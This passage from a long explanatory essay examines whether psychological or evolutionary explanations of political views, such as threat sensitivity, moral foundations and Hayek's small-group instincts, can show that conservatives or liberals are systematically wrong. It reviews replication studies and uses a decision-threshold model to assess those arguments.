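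According to this explanation, natural selection favoured animals that attended to danger first, because an animal can make up for a missed meal but not for a fatal injury. People still differ in how strongly they react to threats, and the explanation predicts that those who react strongly will prefer policies that promise protection and order, such as a strong army and strict policing. Hibbing and colleagues doubt that upbringing explains as much. Apart from party loyalty, parents have only small effects on their children's politics, with correlations of about 0.1 to 0.3. Twin studies suggest that genetic differences account for between a fifth and two-fifths of the variation in opinions on issues like capital punishment.

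Hibbing and colleagues stress that finding such a difference doesn't make one ideology superior to another. The debunking argument goes further. Its premise is that conservatives support tough policies because they are oversensitive to threat, and would have felt threatened whether or not there was any danger. If so, their support is no evidence that the policies are needed. A stronger version adds the premise that their errors always run in the same direction, so that they exaggerate the danger wherever the two sides disagree about it. That would make them anti-reliable on those questions.

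### The Nebraska experiment

Much of the proposal's fame comes from an experiment that Oxley and colleagues (2008) reported in *Political Attitudes Vary with Physiological Traits*. They telephoned a random sample of people in Lincoln, Nebraska, and brought 46 who had strong political views of any kind into a laboratory. The participants filled in a questionnaire and returned about two months later to have their bodily reactions measured.

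The participants looked at 33 images, three of them threatening: a very large spider on a frightened person's face, a dazed person with a bloody face, and an open wound with maggots in it. Sensors recorded their skin conductance, which rises when people sweat. They also heard seven sudden bursts of loud noise while other sensors measured how hard they blinked.

Oxley and colleagues scored each person on 18 issues by how much their answers suggested concern for protecting the United States and its social order. Support for military spending, the death penalty and school prayer raised the score, as did opposition to immigration, gun control and gay marriage. People with above-average scores sweated more at the threatening images, while the others hardly reacted. The difference just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.05). The two groups did not differ in their reactions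 to pictures of a bunny, a bowl of fruit and a happy child. The difference in blinking was weaker (P = 0.10), but became significant when the researchers adjusted for age, sex, income and education.

Oxley and colleagues were more careful than many who retell their findings. They left out economic issues and so declined to call the scores liberal or conservative, and they said that their data could not show what caused what. The study's main weakness is its small sample. With 46 people, an observed correlation of 0.3 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from almost zero to about 0.54.

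### Larger studies of the same reactions

In *Conservatives and liberals have similar physiological responses to threats*, Bakker and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment with 202 people recruited in Philadelphia, using the original images, which the Nebraska team supplied. They preregistered the study, publishing their plan of analysis before collecting the data. Conservatives showed no sign of reacting more strongly, either in this study or in two looser replications, one with 352 Americans and one with 81 Dutch people.

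They also found no evidence of a general bodily trait of sensitivity to threat. If there were such a trait, people who sweated a lot at one threatening image should have tended to sweat a lot at the others. A debunker who says that conservatives are oversensitive to threat assumes that each person has a general level of sensitivity that an experimenter can measure.

In *The psychophysiology of political ideology*, Osmundsen, Hendry and colleagues (2022) ran two more large replications, in Denmark and the United States, and reanalysed all the published studies. The team included Kevin Smith, who had worked on the Nebraska experiment. They found little support for the original claim, and concluded that skin conductance mostly reflects shifts of attention, which have nothing to do with ideology. Skin conductance correlated somewhat with social conservatism in the American data, but not in the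 Danish data. Self-reported feelings were a better predictor, and in both countries people who reported stronger emotional reactions to the threatening images tended to be more conservative.

That result has not held up well either. In *Being of one mind*, Arceneaux, Bakker and Schumacher (2026) measured sweating and reported feelings in two laboratory studies. Sweating didn't predict conservatism. Reported feelings predicted it weakly, and significantly only among the 71 Americans. They then asked 1,094 Americans and 1,249 Dutch people to rate how aroused they felt by pictures of a snake, a spider, a gun and an attack. The relationship with social conservatism was practically zero in both countries. They calculated that the data were more likely if there was no relationship than if there was one, by a factor of about 20 in the United States and 14 in the Netherlands. They quote Hibbing himself,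 who wrote in 2023 that the failed replications raise "questions about the broad generalization" that people on the right are more fearful.

Games and reaction tests have had a similar history. In one game, 58 undergraduates had to decide whether to approach unfamiliar beans that might gain or lose them points, and the conservatives approached fewer. According to a review by Arceneaux and colleagues (2025), *A critical evaluation and research agenda*, later researchers repeated this game and another task with online samples totaling 4,689 people and found no difference between liberals and conservatives.

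In a more favourable review published in November 2025, *Fight, Flight, or Vote Right?*, Dong, Lucifora and colleagues found that 11 of 19 studies supported a link between conservatism and sensitivity to threat, and concluded that the link is probably real but modest. Counting studies in this way gives an experiment on 46 people the same weight as a survey of thousands, and small studies are the most likely to produce a striking result by chance. The supporting studies also link sensitivity to threat with different kinds of conservatism. In the Nebraska experiment, the link was with views on social and security issues. In a brain-scanning study included in the review, the people whose brains responded more to the threat of an electric shock were economic conservatives, and the sample's social views varied too little to test for a link with social conservatism.

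The finding that has held up best is a small correlation between conservatism on social issues and questionnaire measures of traits related to threat, which Arceneaux and colleagues accept as fairly robust in Western countries. The correlation is hard to interpret. Some personality questionnaires ask about matters that are already political, so part of it may come from asking the same thing twice. People's politics may also shape their fears. Live Science's *Conservatives aren't more fearful than liberals, study finds* gives the example of voter fraud in the 2020 American election, which people may have begun to worry about because of their existing political allegiance. In that case the fear did not produce the political view, and the first premise of the debunking argument fails.

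### Different threats worry different people

The images in these experiments show spiders, wounds and weapons, and a person can be calm about those and still worry about paying the rent. In an early reply, *Threat bias, not negativity bias, underpins differences in political ideology*, Lilienfeld and Latzman (2014) objected that the research pointed to a difference in reactions to threat, not to everything negative. Later work suggests that even "threat" is too broad a category.

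The largest study is by Brandt and colleagues, who used 60,378 responses to the World Values Survey from 56 countries. As Dong and colleagues summarise it, the survey covered worries including violence, neighbourhood safety, poverty, economic insecurity and state surveillance, and separated economic from cultural politics. Six kinds of threat were associated with right-wing views and nine with left-wing views. The pattern also varied between countries, and differences in the countries' characteristics explained little of this variation. Dolan (2024), in *Yet another study disputes link between conservatism and negativity bias*, describes a laboratory study with similar results, in which conservatives played more cautiously than liberals in a game about survival but less cautiously in a game about losing money.

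Another cross-cultural study, which Arceneaux and colleagues discuss, suggests that people on the right worry more about intentional harm, such as terrorism and war, while people on the left worry more about unintentional harm, such as disease, overpopulation and climate change. In three experimental studies, reminding people of threats such as pollution and inadequate health care increased their support for liberal policies.

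These findings limit what a debunker could explain even if the bodily differences were real. A general sensitivity to danger might make one camp wrong about policing, borders and defence together, but not about the minimum wage or carbon taxes, since conservatives are the side less worried about climate change. The explanation also depends on which policies a researcher classes as protective. Oxley and colleagues counted opposition to gun control as protective, but someone who wants gun control because of school shootings would count support for it as protective.

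### When caution is a mistake

Joshi argues that even if conservatives really are more sensitive to danger, and this explains their views on crime and security, it doesn't follow that they are wrong. How much attention people should pay to danger depends on how dangerous the world is. A strong negativity bias helps people notice deadly threats in a dangerous place, but leads them to take needless precautions in a safe one. To discredit either side, one would have to find out what level of sensitivity suits present conditions and then show that this side is further from it than the other.

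A simple decision rule makes the point precise. A doctor has to decide whether to isolate a patient who may have an infection. Let *p* be the probability that the patient has it, *F* the cost of a false alarm (isolating someone who is healthy), and *M* the cost of a miss (letting an infected patient spread the disease). Suppose for simplicity that isolation always works and that isolating an infected patient costs nothing extra. If the doctor isolates the patient, the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. If the doctor doesn't, it is *pM*. Isolation is the cheaper choice when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which is to say when

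*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*).

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. If the two are equally bad, it is 0.5. A cautious doctor isolates anyone with more than a 10% chance of infection, while a relaxed doctor does so only above 50%. In the table comparing them, a false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm.

| Infection | Chance that the patient has it | Cost of a miss | Correct threshold | Expected cost of isolating | Expected cost of not isolating | Who decides correctly |
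|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous and common | 0.30 | 9 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 2.70 | The cautious doctor |
| Mild and common | 0.30 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.30 | The relaxed doctor |
| Dangerous and rare | 0.05 | 9 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.45 | Both |

The first and second rows differ only in how much harm a missed infection does. The doctors are the same and the patients are equally likely to be infected, but this difference makes the cautious doctor's disposition good in the first row and bad in the second.

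In the first row, the cautious doctor makes the right decision every time about whether to isolate a patient, even though 70% of the patients isolated turn out to be healthy. A critic who treated each isolation as a claim that the patient is infected would count the doctor as right only 30% of the time, but the doctor only had to decide whether to isolate the patient. So pointing out that most of the things conservatives worry about never happen isn't enough to show that their judgment is unreliable, just as insuring a house against fire isn't shown to be a mistake by the fact that most houses never burn down.

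The third row shows that a sensitive alarm can still depend on the truth. The cautious doctor does not isolate patients with a 5% chance of infection, and so responds to the evidence like anyone else, but acts at a lower probability of infection. To show that conservatives' caution is insensitive to the truth, a debunker would need evidence that their support for a policy stays the same when the danger rises or falls.

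If the cautious doctor puts the chance of infection at 30% when the evidence supports 3%, the mistake is in the estimate, not the threshold. The word "bias" can refer to a mistaken estimate, a low threshold, or simply being more upset by the thought of illness. The experiments with images measured how upset people were, and a reaction such as sweating at a photograph of a spider is neither accurate nor inaccurate. The experiments didn't measure how likely participants thought any harm was, or compare those estimates with the real figures.

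### Turning the argument round

A conservative can use the same data against liberals. People who hardly react to threatening images, the conservative might say, would feel safe whether or not they were, so their opposition to tougher policing is no evidence that the streets are safe enough. They may also have grown up in places where somebody else dealt with the danger. This argument matches the original step by step, and the laboratory results favour neither version. Both also face the difficulty that liberals seem more cautious about pollution and conservatives more cautious about terrorism.

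The two doctors agree about every patient whose chance of infection is below 10% or above 50%, and disagree about everyone in between. If the correct threshold is 10%, the cautious doctor is right in every disagreement; if it is 50%, the relaxed doctor is. In the same way, a difference in temperament alone could make one political camp wrong on a whole range of contested questions, provided that these questions all depend on the same kind of risk. Joshi challenges partisans to provide this sort of mechanism, but either side could appeal to it equally well.

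If the correct threshold is somewhere in the middle, each doctor is right about some of the patients. Joshi suggests that a partisan could then claim their own side's average level of caution is closer to the best level, but even if it is, that would not show that the side is right more often. Suppose a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, so that the correct threshold is 0.2, which is much closer to the cautious doctor's 0.1 than to the relaxed doctor's 0.5. The doctors disagree about 100 patients, of whom 70 have a 15% chance of infection and 30 have a 40% chance. The cautious doctor would isolate all of them and be right about 30, while the relaxed doctor would isolate none and be right about 70.

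Yet the relaxed doctor's mistakes do more damage. The cautious doctor's 70 needless isolations each add 0.25 to the expected harm (0.85 instead of 0.60), for a total of 17.5. The relaxed doctor's 30 failures to isolate each add 1 (1.6 instead of 0.6), for a total of 30. A hospital that could employ only one of them should choose the cautious doctor, even though that doctor is wrong in most of their disagreements. Similarly, the political side that is right more often about a danger may not be the one whose policies would do less harm.

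### What one would have to measure

Deciding between the two versions of the argument would require comparing each side's caution with the actual risk on a particular question. One such question is whether courts should hold more defendants in jail before trial. Here a false alarm is detaining someone who would have committed no serious crime, and a miss is releasing someone who then commits one. The relevant risk is the risk from the defendants whom one side would release and the other would detain, not the overall crime rate.

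That risk is hard to measure, since we can't observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. But judges differ in strictness, and some courts assign cases to them more or less at random. Suppose that out of every 100 defendants, strict judges release 60, who go on to commit four serious crimes, and lenient judges release 80, who commit five. The 20 extra releases led to one extra crime, so the risk from the additional defendants released by lenient judges is about 5%. By the decision rule, detaining them is worth it only if one such crime is worse than 19 needless detentions.

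A researcher could ask people on both sides beforehand what they thought the figure was. If conservatives said 30%, they exaggerated the danger, and if liberals said 1%, they underestimated it. If both said 5% and still disagreed, their disagreement would be about how bad a crime is compared with jailing an innocent person. Measuring the risk can't settle that, although it would help to know who is harmed by each kind of error. People may underestimate the harm of a false alarm when they expect it to fall on somebody else, and the harm of a miss when they live far from the crime.

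Infection raises the same problem, but it is less clear which side is more sensitive to the threat. In a study of the COVID-19 pandemic that Dong and colleagues describe, conservatives at first thought a second wave less likely than liberals did, but they behaved more like liberals once they saw the virus as a more active threat. In another study, Americans who were more worried about catching the disease scored higher on conservatism. To judge whether a side was too cautious in supporting school closures, one would need to know the risk of serious illness at each age, how many infections the closures prevented, and how much the lost teaching harmed students. One would also have to judge people by the evidence available at the time, because a precaution can be sensible even if the danger turns out to be small.

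With such figures, however, the psychological explanation adds little. If detention does more harm than good, a conservative who supports it is mistaken whether or not they are fearful. The explanation would be useful mainly on questions for which nobody has such figures. Someone might argue that because conservatives overestimated the danger from defendants awaiting trial, they are probably overestimating the danger from immigration too. That inference holds only if their sensitivity to threat is much the same from one threat to the next, but the survey of 56 countries found that worries about different threats are associated with different political views.

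## Loyalty, authority and sanctity as sources of moral belief

Different people worry about different threats, so a general sensitivity to danger could explain only part of what divides the two camps. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt has proposed that conservatives respond to several kinds of moral consideration to which liberals give little weight, a difference that would explain more of the divide.

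According to Haidt's moral foundations theory, natural selection gave human beings a small set of moral sensitivities, five in the original version, which each culture then develops in its own way. Haidt compares these sensitivities to taste buds.

| Foundation | What people respond to | An act that would offend them |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Suffering and need | Kicking a dog |
| Fairness | Cheating and failure to reciprocate | Taking full pay for half the work |
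| Loyalty | Whether people stand by their group | Selling your country's secrets |
| Authority | Rank, and whether people behave as their position requires | Shouting at a judge in court |
| Sanctity | Contamination of the body or of sacred things | Eating a pet that has died |

Psychologists call care and fairness the individualizing foundations, because they protect individual people, and loyalty, authority and sanctity the binding foundations, because they hold groups together. In *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (2009), Jesse Graham, Haidt and Brian Nosek compared liberals and conservatives in four studies. They asked people which considerations matter in deciding whether something is wrong, had them judge particular statements, asked how much money they would want for breaking a taboo, and counted moral words in sermons from liberal and conservative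 churches. Liberals consistently relied more on care and fairness than on the other three, while conservatives relied on all five more equally.

Haidt writes on his website that liberals try to create a morality from care and fairness alone. The studies support a weaker claim, since liberals gave the other foundations less weight, but still some.

### A liberal argument and its mirror image

Joshi uses Haidt's findings to construct an argument that liberals could make. On this argument, concern for loyalty, authority and sanctity spread because it helped groups hold together and compete. It would have spread whether or not the moral beliefs it produced were true, so it is a poor guide to what is right. Conservatives feel this concern more strongly than liberals do, and therefore err in the same direction on the questions it influences. A sense that fetuses and marriage are sacred might explain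 conservative views on abortion and same-sex marriage, and loyalty to the nation might explain support for tighter borders.

Conservatives also have the care and fairness foundations, so they will be right about many other things, such as that there are moral reasons to reduce poverty. The argument therefore doesn't portray them as morally perverse. Liberals only have to show that the binding foundations are unrelated to the truth, not that they steer people towards falsehood.

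Suppose that care and fairness give the right answer to 80% of yes/no moral questions of every kind, and that liberals always follow them. Conservatives do the same on 60 questions out of 100, but on the other 40 a binding foundation gives them a strong feeling, which they follow instead. If that feeling is unrelated to the truth, it will agree with care and fairness on about 20 of the 40 questions. The two sides disagree only on the other 20, and liberals are right on 16 of them. The second row of the table shows what happens if the binding foundations are instead right on 16 of the 20, while everything else stays the same.

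| When the binding foundations conflict with care and fairness, they are | Questions liberals get right, out of 100 | Questions conservatives get right, out of 100 | Contested questions liberals get right, out of 20 | Contested questions conservatives get right, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually wrong | 80 | 68 | 16 | 4 |
| Usually right | 68 | 80 | 4 | 16 |

In the first row, conservatives are reliable about morality as a whole but anti-reliable on the contested questions. They also make the same mistakes as one another. The laypeople in Joshi's physics quiz guess independently, so their answers vary, but people who share a feeling about marriage will give the same answer even if the feeling carries no information. Low intelligence would not produce this pattern, and a difference in caution would produce it only on questions about danger. Joshi therefore considers moral foundations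 the most promising explanation of how an entire side could be wrong wherever the two sides disagree.

Conservatives can reply that people really do owe something to their country, their parents and the dead. On this view, someone who doesn't feel these obligations is like a cook who can't taste salt. Such a cook judges many dishes well but oversalts or undersalts the rest. In the subtitle of a 2007 paper, Haidt and Graham claim that conservatives have moral intuitions "that liberals may not recognize". In a later study, Graham, Nosek and Haidt asked 2,212 Americans to fill in a moral questionnaire either for themselves or as a typical liberal or conservative would. Participants of all political leanings exaggerated the differences between the camps, and liberals were the least accurate.

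That result shows that liberals misjudge what conservatives think, not that they misjudge what is right. Having more foundations isn't an advantage in itself. A thermometer that also responded to noise would be worse than an ordinary one. Joshi allows that one side might show that its foundations are the better guide to moral truth, and so does not conclude that the two sides are in a stalemate. But surveys of who has which feelings can't show this, because the results would be the same whichever row of the table is correct.

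Either version would also leave some of the nine issues in Joshi's argument unexplained. Sanctity may be relevant to abortion and marriage, loyalty to immigration, and authority to policing, but none of the three is obviously relevant to carbon taxes or the minimum wage.

### What the questionnaire measures

Most of the evidence comes from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, in which people rate 30 statements and considerations. One statement on its sanctity scale is "Chastity is an important and valuable virtue." Joshi points out that chastity is a prominent value among social conservatives, so unsurprisingly, people who agree with the statement tend to call themselves conservative. That correlation doesn't show that liberals lack a sense of sanctity. Haidt told Joshi that liberals may have such feelings about the environment or wasting food.

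*Moral foundations, political identity and culture outside the USA* (Castilla-Estévez, 2026) combined 46 studies with 96,851 participants in total. The table gives each foundation's average correlation with conservative or right-wing identification. To show how large these correlations are, it also gives the chance that someone who scores above the median on a foundation belongs to the more conservative half of the population, assuming that the scores follow a joint normal distribution.

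| Foundation | Correlation with conservatism | Chance of being in the more conservative half |
|---|---|---|
| Care | −0.15 | 45% |
| Fairness | −0.24 | 42% |
| Loyalty | 0.28 | 59% |
| Authority | 0.39 | 63% |
| Sanctity | 0.36 | 62% |

These differences are real, but a debunker who guessed from people's politics that they care strongly about sanctity would often be wrong. The correlations for every foundation except care were stronger in studies that used the standard 30-item questionnaire than in studies that used other scales. The gap was widest for sanctity, as one would expect if items like the one on chastity inflate the correlation. Castilla-Estévez notes that the choice of scale should matter little if the scales all measure the same thing.

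Much of the early data came from volunteers on YourMorals.org, a website that Haidt and colleagues run. *Moral foundations and political orientation* (Kivikangas, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues, 2021) compared 192,870 of these volunteers with 33,804 people from other samples. The same basic pattern appeared in both groups, but the correlations were larger among the volunteers, partly because they were more interested in politics. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Kivikangas adds that among Black and Hispanic people with little interest in politics, liberals and conservatives did not differ on the foundations.

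The difference disappears among people who pay little attention to politics, which would be odd if the foundations were deep sources of political opinion. One explanation is that people learn from their political side which moral feelings to endorse. Peter Hatemi, Charles Crabtree and Kevin Smith tested this in their 2019 paper *Ideology Justifies Morality*, using surveys that questioned the same people more than once, and found that people's political views predicted their later moral foundations. To the extent that politics shapes the foundations, the debunking argument lacks its first premise, that the foundations produce the politics.

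Similar doubts affect the authority scale. Jeremy Frimer and colleagues found that conservatives' more positive view of obedience depended on whom people were obeying, and that liberals viewed obedience to liberal authorities more favourably than conservatives did. But van Leeuwen, van Lissa and colleagues, in *Morality as cooperation, politics as conflict*, used a scale based on a rival theory of morality and found that conservatism was associated with valuing deference in samples from the United States, Denmark, the Netherlands and an international online population. The authority finding therefore doesn't depend entirely on one questionnaire, though questions about deference may still make people think of conservative authorities.

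The questionnaire's developers have since replaced it. Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023), in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, accept that answers to items on the same scale often did not correlate well, especially outside rich Western countries. Their new version also divides fairness into equality, which is concern for equal treatment and equal outcomes, and proportionality, which is concern that people be rewarded in proportion to their merit or contribution. Someone who opposes racial preferences in university admissions may care a great deal about proportionality.

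This makes it harder to say that liberals are the side that cares about fairness. *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community* reports that progressives prioritize care and especially equality, while proportionality appeals to both sides. Musa, Müller and Hopp (2026), in *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany*, instead group proportionality with the binding foundations and predict that it will be associated with conservatism. If they are right, a liberal debunker would have to explain why rewarding people for what they contribute is also a distortion, which is a much less attractive claim than saying that disgust is.

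### Disgust and harm

Disgust is supposed to be the emotion behind much of the sanctity foundation. Yoel Inbar and colleagues found in 2009 that people who are easily disgusted tend to be more conservative, particularly about abortion and gay marriage. But questionnaires that list disgusting things have the same weakness as the statement about chastity. In *Is Disgust a "Conservative" Emotion?*, Julia Elad-Strenger, Jutta Proch and Thomas Kessler varied the lists across five studies and found that the relationship between disgust and politics changed with the items listed. When they asked how easily people feel disgust without naming anything disgusting, liberals and conservatives did not differ.

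Liberals also condemn some acts as desecration. Frimer, Caitlin Tell and Haidt studied reactions to climbers' treatment of Cerro Torre, a peak in Patagonia, and found that liberals objected to defiling the mountain even though nobody was hurt. If liberals and conservatives both treat some things as sacred, but not the same things, a general argument against relying on sanctity in moral judgment counts against some environmental opinions as well as conservative ones.

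There is also little evidence that a passing feeling of disgust changes moral judgments. In some early experiments, people judged acts more harshly after smelling something foul or sitting at a dirty desk. Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined the available studies in 2015 and found a very small average effect, which disappeared when they corrected for journals' preference for positive results. A lifelong tendency to feel disgust could still shape someone's opinions, but these experiments can't show that it does.

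The psychologist Kurt Gray goes further and denies that sanctity is a separate source of moral judgment. Gray and Chelsea Schein argue that people judge an act wrong when they see it as deliberate harm to a vulnerable victim. On their view, a conservative who condemns pornography sees it as damaging children, marriages or the people who watch it. Gray and Jonathan Keeney also found that the sanctity scenarios in earlier studies were stranger and less serious than the scenarios about harm, so people may have been responding to the strangeness of the scenarios.

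Haidt replies that people judge an act wrong first and invent the harm afterwards. In interviews, Haidt and colleagues described a brother and sister who secretly sleep together once, using contraception, and are glad they did. Many people condemned this, suggested one harm after another, and kept to their judgment when the interviewer reminded them that the story ruled each one out. Gray's group answers that people are more likely to see victims in supposedly victimless acts when they have to judge quickly. If finding a victim took deliberate effort, time pressure wouldn't make people more likely to see one. People may also not believe a story in which incest is certain to do no damage.

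If Gray is right, liberals can't discredit conservative opinions by tracing them to foundations other than care, because conservatives rely on care too. On Gray's view, the two sides disagree about who can suffer harm and how badly. Each side could still accuse the other of misjudging this, and some of those accusations concern facts, such as whether a fetus at a given stage can feel pain. But measuring pain won't settle the moral question of whether ending the fetus's life wrongs it.

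### Why only three of the five

Even if Haidt is right about the foundations and they produce the two camps' opinions, the liberal argument may also undermine the convictions the debunker wants to keep, which is the problem Kahane saw in evolutionary debunking. *Moral foundations theory, political identity, and the depiction of morality* traces care to the protection of community members, and fairness to the advantages of cooperating and discouraging free-riders.

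The philosopher Peter Singer has defended this kind of selective debunking in a different area of ethics. Most people think it permissible to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but wrong to stop it by pushing a large man off a footbridge into its path. Joshua Greene and colleagues scanned people's brains while they considered such cases, and found more activity in regions associated with emotion when the cases involved direct bodily force. In the 2005 paper *Ethics and Intuitions*, Singer argues that people evolved a strong aversion to killing at close range because, for most of human history, they could kill only that way. He thinks it makes no moral difference whether a method of killing is ancient or recent, so he gives the aversion little weight. But he suggests that the judgment that five deaths are worse than one comes from reason.

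In *Moral Tribes*, Greene takes a similar view of the binding foundations. Greene argues that American social conservatives value their own tribe's authorities and sacred things, not authority and sanctity as such, since they show little reverence for other people's leaders and scriptures. Greene recommends judging policies by how they affect everyone's happiness, a standard that people from any tribe can understand. A conservative might answer that revering one's own traditions is what loyalty means, and that nobody criticises parents for failing to love all children equally.

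Selim Berker objects that the science adds nothing to Singer and Greene's argument. To discredit the verdict about the footbridge, one has to make the moral judgment that it doesn't matter whether a killing involves pushing somebody. Anyone who accepts that judgment already has a reason to reject the verdict, without evidence from brain scans or prehistory. The same objection applies to debunking the binding foundations. A liberal who is sure that national borders have no moral importance can reject a loyalty-based case for closing them on that ground alone, and a conservative who thinks borders do matter will not change their mind on learning that loyalty evolved.

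In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Sharon Street argues that natural selection has influenced nearly all our values, so the evolutionary argument applies to more than a few intuitions. Someone who believes in moral truths independent of human attitudes then has two options. They can say that selection had no tendency to lead us towards those truths, in which case it would be a remarkable coincidence if our values were even roughly right. Or they can say that selection favoured ancestors who grasped moral truths, but Street thinks this is a worse scientific explanation than the hypothesis that certain values helped people survive and reproduce. Careful reflection doesn't solve the problem, because people assess each value using others that selection has also influenced.

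Street herself concludes that moral truths depend on our attitudes. On this view, what a person has reason to do depends on what follows from that person's values. A liberal can accept this and keep compassion as a moral value, but then a conservative can do the same with loyalty.

The liberal needs to find a fault in the binding foundations that care lacks. Loyalty is unreliable on certain questions. When two countries both claim an island, loyalty inclines the citizens of each to think it belongs to them, and they can't all be right. We can see that loyalty is a poor guide here without knowing who owns the island. But this doesn't refute the view that people should put their own country first, since citizens of both countries might be right to do so. Compassion can also mislead in this way, since people who see pictures of only one side's dead are likely to blame the other side.

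A liberal can argue against sanctity by citing its past errors. Disgust probably evolved to protect against disease, and such a system should produce many false alarms. Many Americans once felt disgust at interracial marriage, which both camps now accept. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum uses cases like this to argue that disgust is an unreliable basis for law. Leon Kass, who opposed human cloning in the 1997 essay *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, admitted that people have got over some past repugnances. But he argued that hardly anyone can fully explain what is wrong with eating human flesh or mutilating a corpse, and that we would be foolish to distrust our horror at these acts.

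Examples on which both camps agree are the right kind of evidence because they don't presuppose either side's answers to the contested questions. But a handful can't show how often sanctity misleads people, and the same test would have to apply to care. In twentieth-century Australia, for example, officials took many Aboriginal children from their families and said it was for the children's good.

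### Wrong, or right by other values

Even a fair count of past errors would need a standard for what counts as an error. Suppose a school bans phones, and pupils become more respectful but less happy. Someone who cares only about their happiness will count the ban as a mistake, while someone who thinks respect for teachers is good in itself may not. They may disagree in this way even if they agree on every fact about the school. Calling authority a distorting influence here assumes that respect has no value of its own, which the defender of the ban denies.

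Piovarchy uses the example of the left-leaning Australian who distrusts Donald Trump's choice of Supreme Court nominee to distinguish such a disagreement from anti-reliability. If someone asked Trump which candidates would vote to overturn *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that established a constitutional right to abortion, his answers would probably resemble those of left-leaning politicians and nonpartisan experts. An anti-reliable judge of candidates would get that question wrong too. The court overturned *Roe* in 2022, and all three justices Trump had appointed voted with the majority.

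The same test would help with the moral foundations. Conservatives could predict which school rules make pupils more respectful, or which ceremonies strengthen a regiment, and liberals could predict which welfare programmes most reduce hardship. If both groups predict well, each is a competent judge of what serves its own values. A liberal may then reverse conservatives' advice on sanctity, just as the Australian reverses Trump's, but only because the advice reliably serves a value the liberal rejects. The psychological explanation won't have shown that conservatives reason badly.

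None of this implies that all values are equally good. A person who thinks the suffering of foreigners counts for nothing may be morally mistaken, even if they pursue their country's interests skilfully. If there are moral truths and conservatives' values are wrong, conservatives could be anti-reliable about what ought to be done while being reliable about the consequences of doing it. A liberal would need moral arguments to show that conservatives' values are wrong, as would a conservative who made the same claim about liberals.

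If moral claims can't be true or false, neither camp can be reliable or anti-reliable about the moral part of politics. The philosopher A. J. Ayer defended this view of moral claims in 1936, arguing that to call something wrong is to express a feeling about it, much like booing a football team. But someone can say "If abortion is wrong, then paying for one is wrong" without booing abortion, and if they also accept that abortion is wrong, it follows that paying for one is wrong. It is hard to see how a boo could be a premise in such an argument. As Joshi says, later philosophers in Ayer's tradition therefore found ways to allow that moral claims are true or false. Most partisans also believe that their opponents are mistaken, not just that they have different tastes.

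Many contested questions also have a factual part, which people can get wrong whatever their values. Some opponents of same-sex marriage predicted that it would weaken marriage between men and women, but a 2024 review by the RAND Corporation found no evidence that it had. When the United States cut back cash welfare in 1996, opponents warned that the law would push about a million more children into poverty. Child poverty fell over the next four years, although a strong economy makes it hard to say what the law contributed. These results count against the people who made the predictions, but not against a conservative who objected to changing what marriage is or a liberal who thought the country owed poor families an income whether or not the parents worked.

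## Small-group instincts as an explanation of economic views

Contested questions about the economy are unusually factual. Researchers can often find out what happened after a government capped a price or raised a tariff. The best-known evolutionary argument against the left is also about economics. The economist Friedrich Hayek set it out in a 1976 lecture, "The Atavism of Social Justice". He thought the demand for redistribution was an atavism, a trait that survives from an earlier stage of evolution.

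### Hayek's argument

In the lecture, published in the Centre for Independent Studies' *Social Justice, Socialism and Democracy*, Hayek points out that people have farmed for only about 10,000 years. Before that, they spent at least a hundred times as long in hunting bands of about 50 people. The members of a band pursued a common purpose under a leader and divided the catch according to each person's importance to the group. Hayek thought many of the moral feelings suited to this life had probably become innate, including the feeling that a group should share what it has according to a common view of who deserves what.

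A market doesn't share things out in that way. Hayek gives the example of Stone Age traders who took flint axes from Britain across the Channel. They only wanted the best price, but they helped strangers far more than they could have helped their neighbours. In a large market, people can learn from prices where their work is most useful, but only if pay depends on what buyers will give and not on what sellers deserve. So some people grow rich by luck and others work hard for little. Someone with the moral feelings of a hunting band will see this as a bad division of the catch and want the government to correct it.

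Hayek warned that such corrections would spoil the information in prices and leave less for everybody, including the poor, though he accepted that society might provide "a decent minimum" outside the market. He added in a book of the same year that imposing tribal morals on a market society would threaten the survival of the large population it supports (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2014).

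Evolutionary psychologists call this kind of problem a mismatch, in which an instinct that worked well in the conditions where it evolved can mislead people in new ones. For example, the taste for sugar that led foragers to ripe fruit now leads shoppers to soft drinks. Hayek can therefore grant that the sharing instinct was a good guide in a hunting band, whereas the evolutionary arguments that Kahane described involve a process that never tracked the truth.

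A mismatch shows only that an intuition is unsupported, not that it is false. A craving for sugar is a poor guide to diet, but a runner who craves it near the end of a marathon may well need it. If Hayek is right about the instincts, someone's feeling that bankers earn too much is no evidence either way about whether their pay is fair.

Hayek needs his other arguments to show that redistribution is a mistake. One is that a market's results can't be just or unjust, because nobody distributes them. Another is that redistribution reduces total wealth. Both would count against the left even if evolution had not shaped its views.

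### Folk beliefs about trade, markets and welfare

Hayek's account of our instincts was mostly speculation. Boyer (2021), in *How People Think about the Economy*, reprints a more detailed theory that he developed with the political scientist Michael Bang Petersen. It concerns folk-economic beliefs, the beliefs about the economy that are common among people without training in economics. Boyer and Petersen propose that the mind has specialised systems for dealing with other people, such as one for detecting cheats and another for managing alliances. Each system responds only to certain cues, which economic news often contains.

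A headline about China selling more to the United States, for example, mentions two groups and a transfer between them. The system for alliances treats a rival group's gain as a loss, so trade looks like a contest that one country must lose. If this is right, Americans should worry more about China's prosperity than Texans do about Vermont's. The theory also explains how people can believe both that immigrants take jobs and that they live on welfare. Newcomers to a group receive benefits before they have contributed anything, so receiving either jobs or welfare can make them look like cheats.

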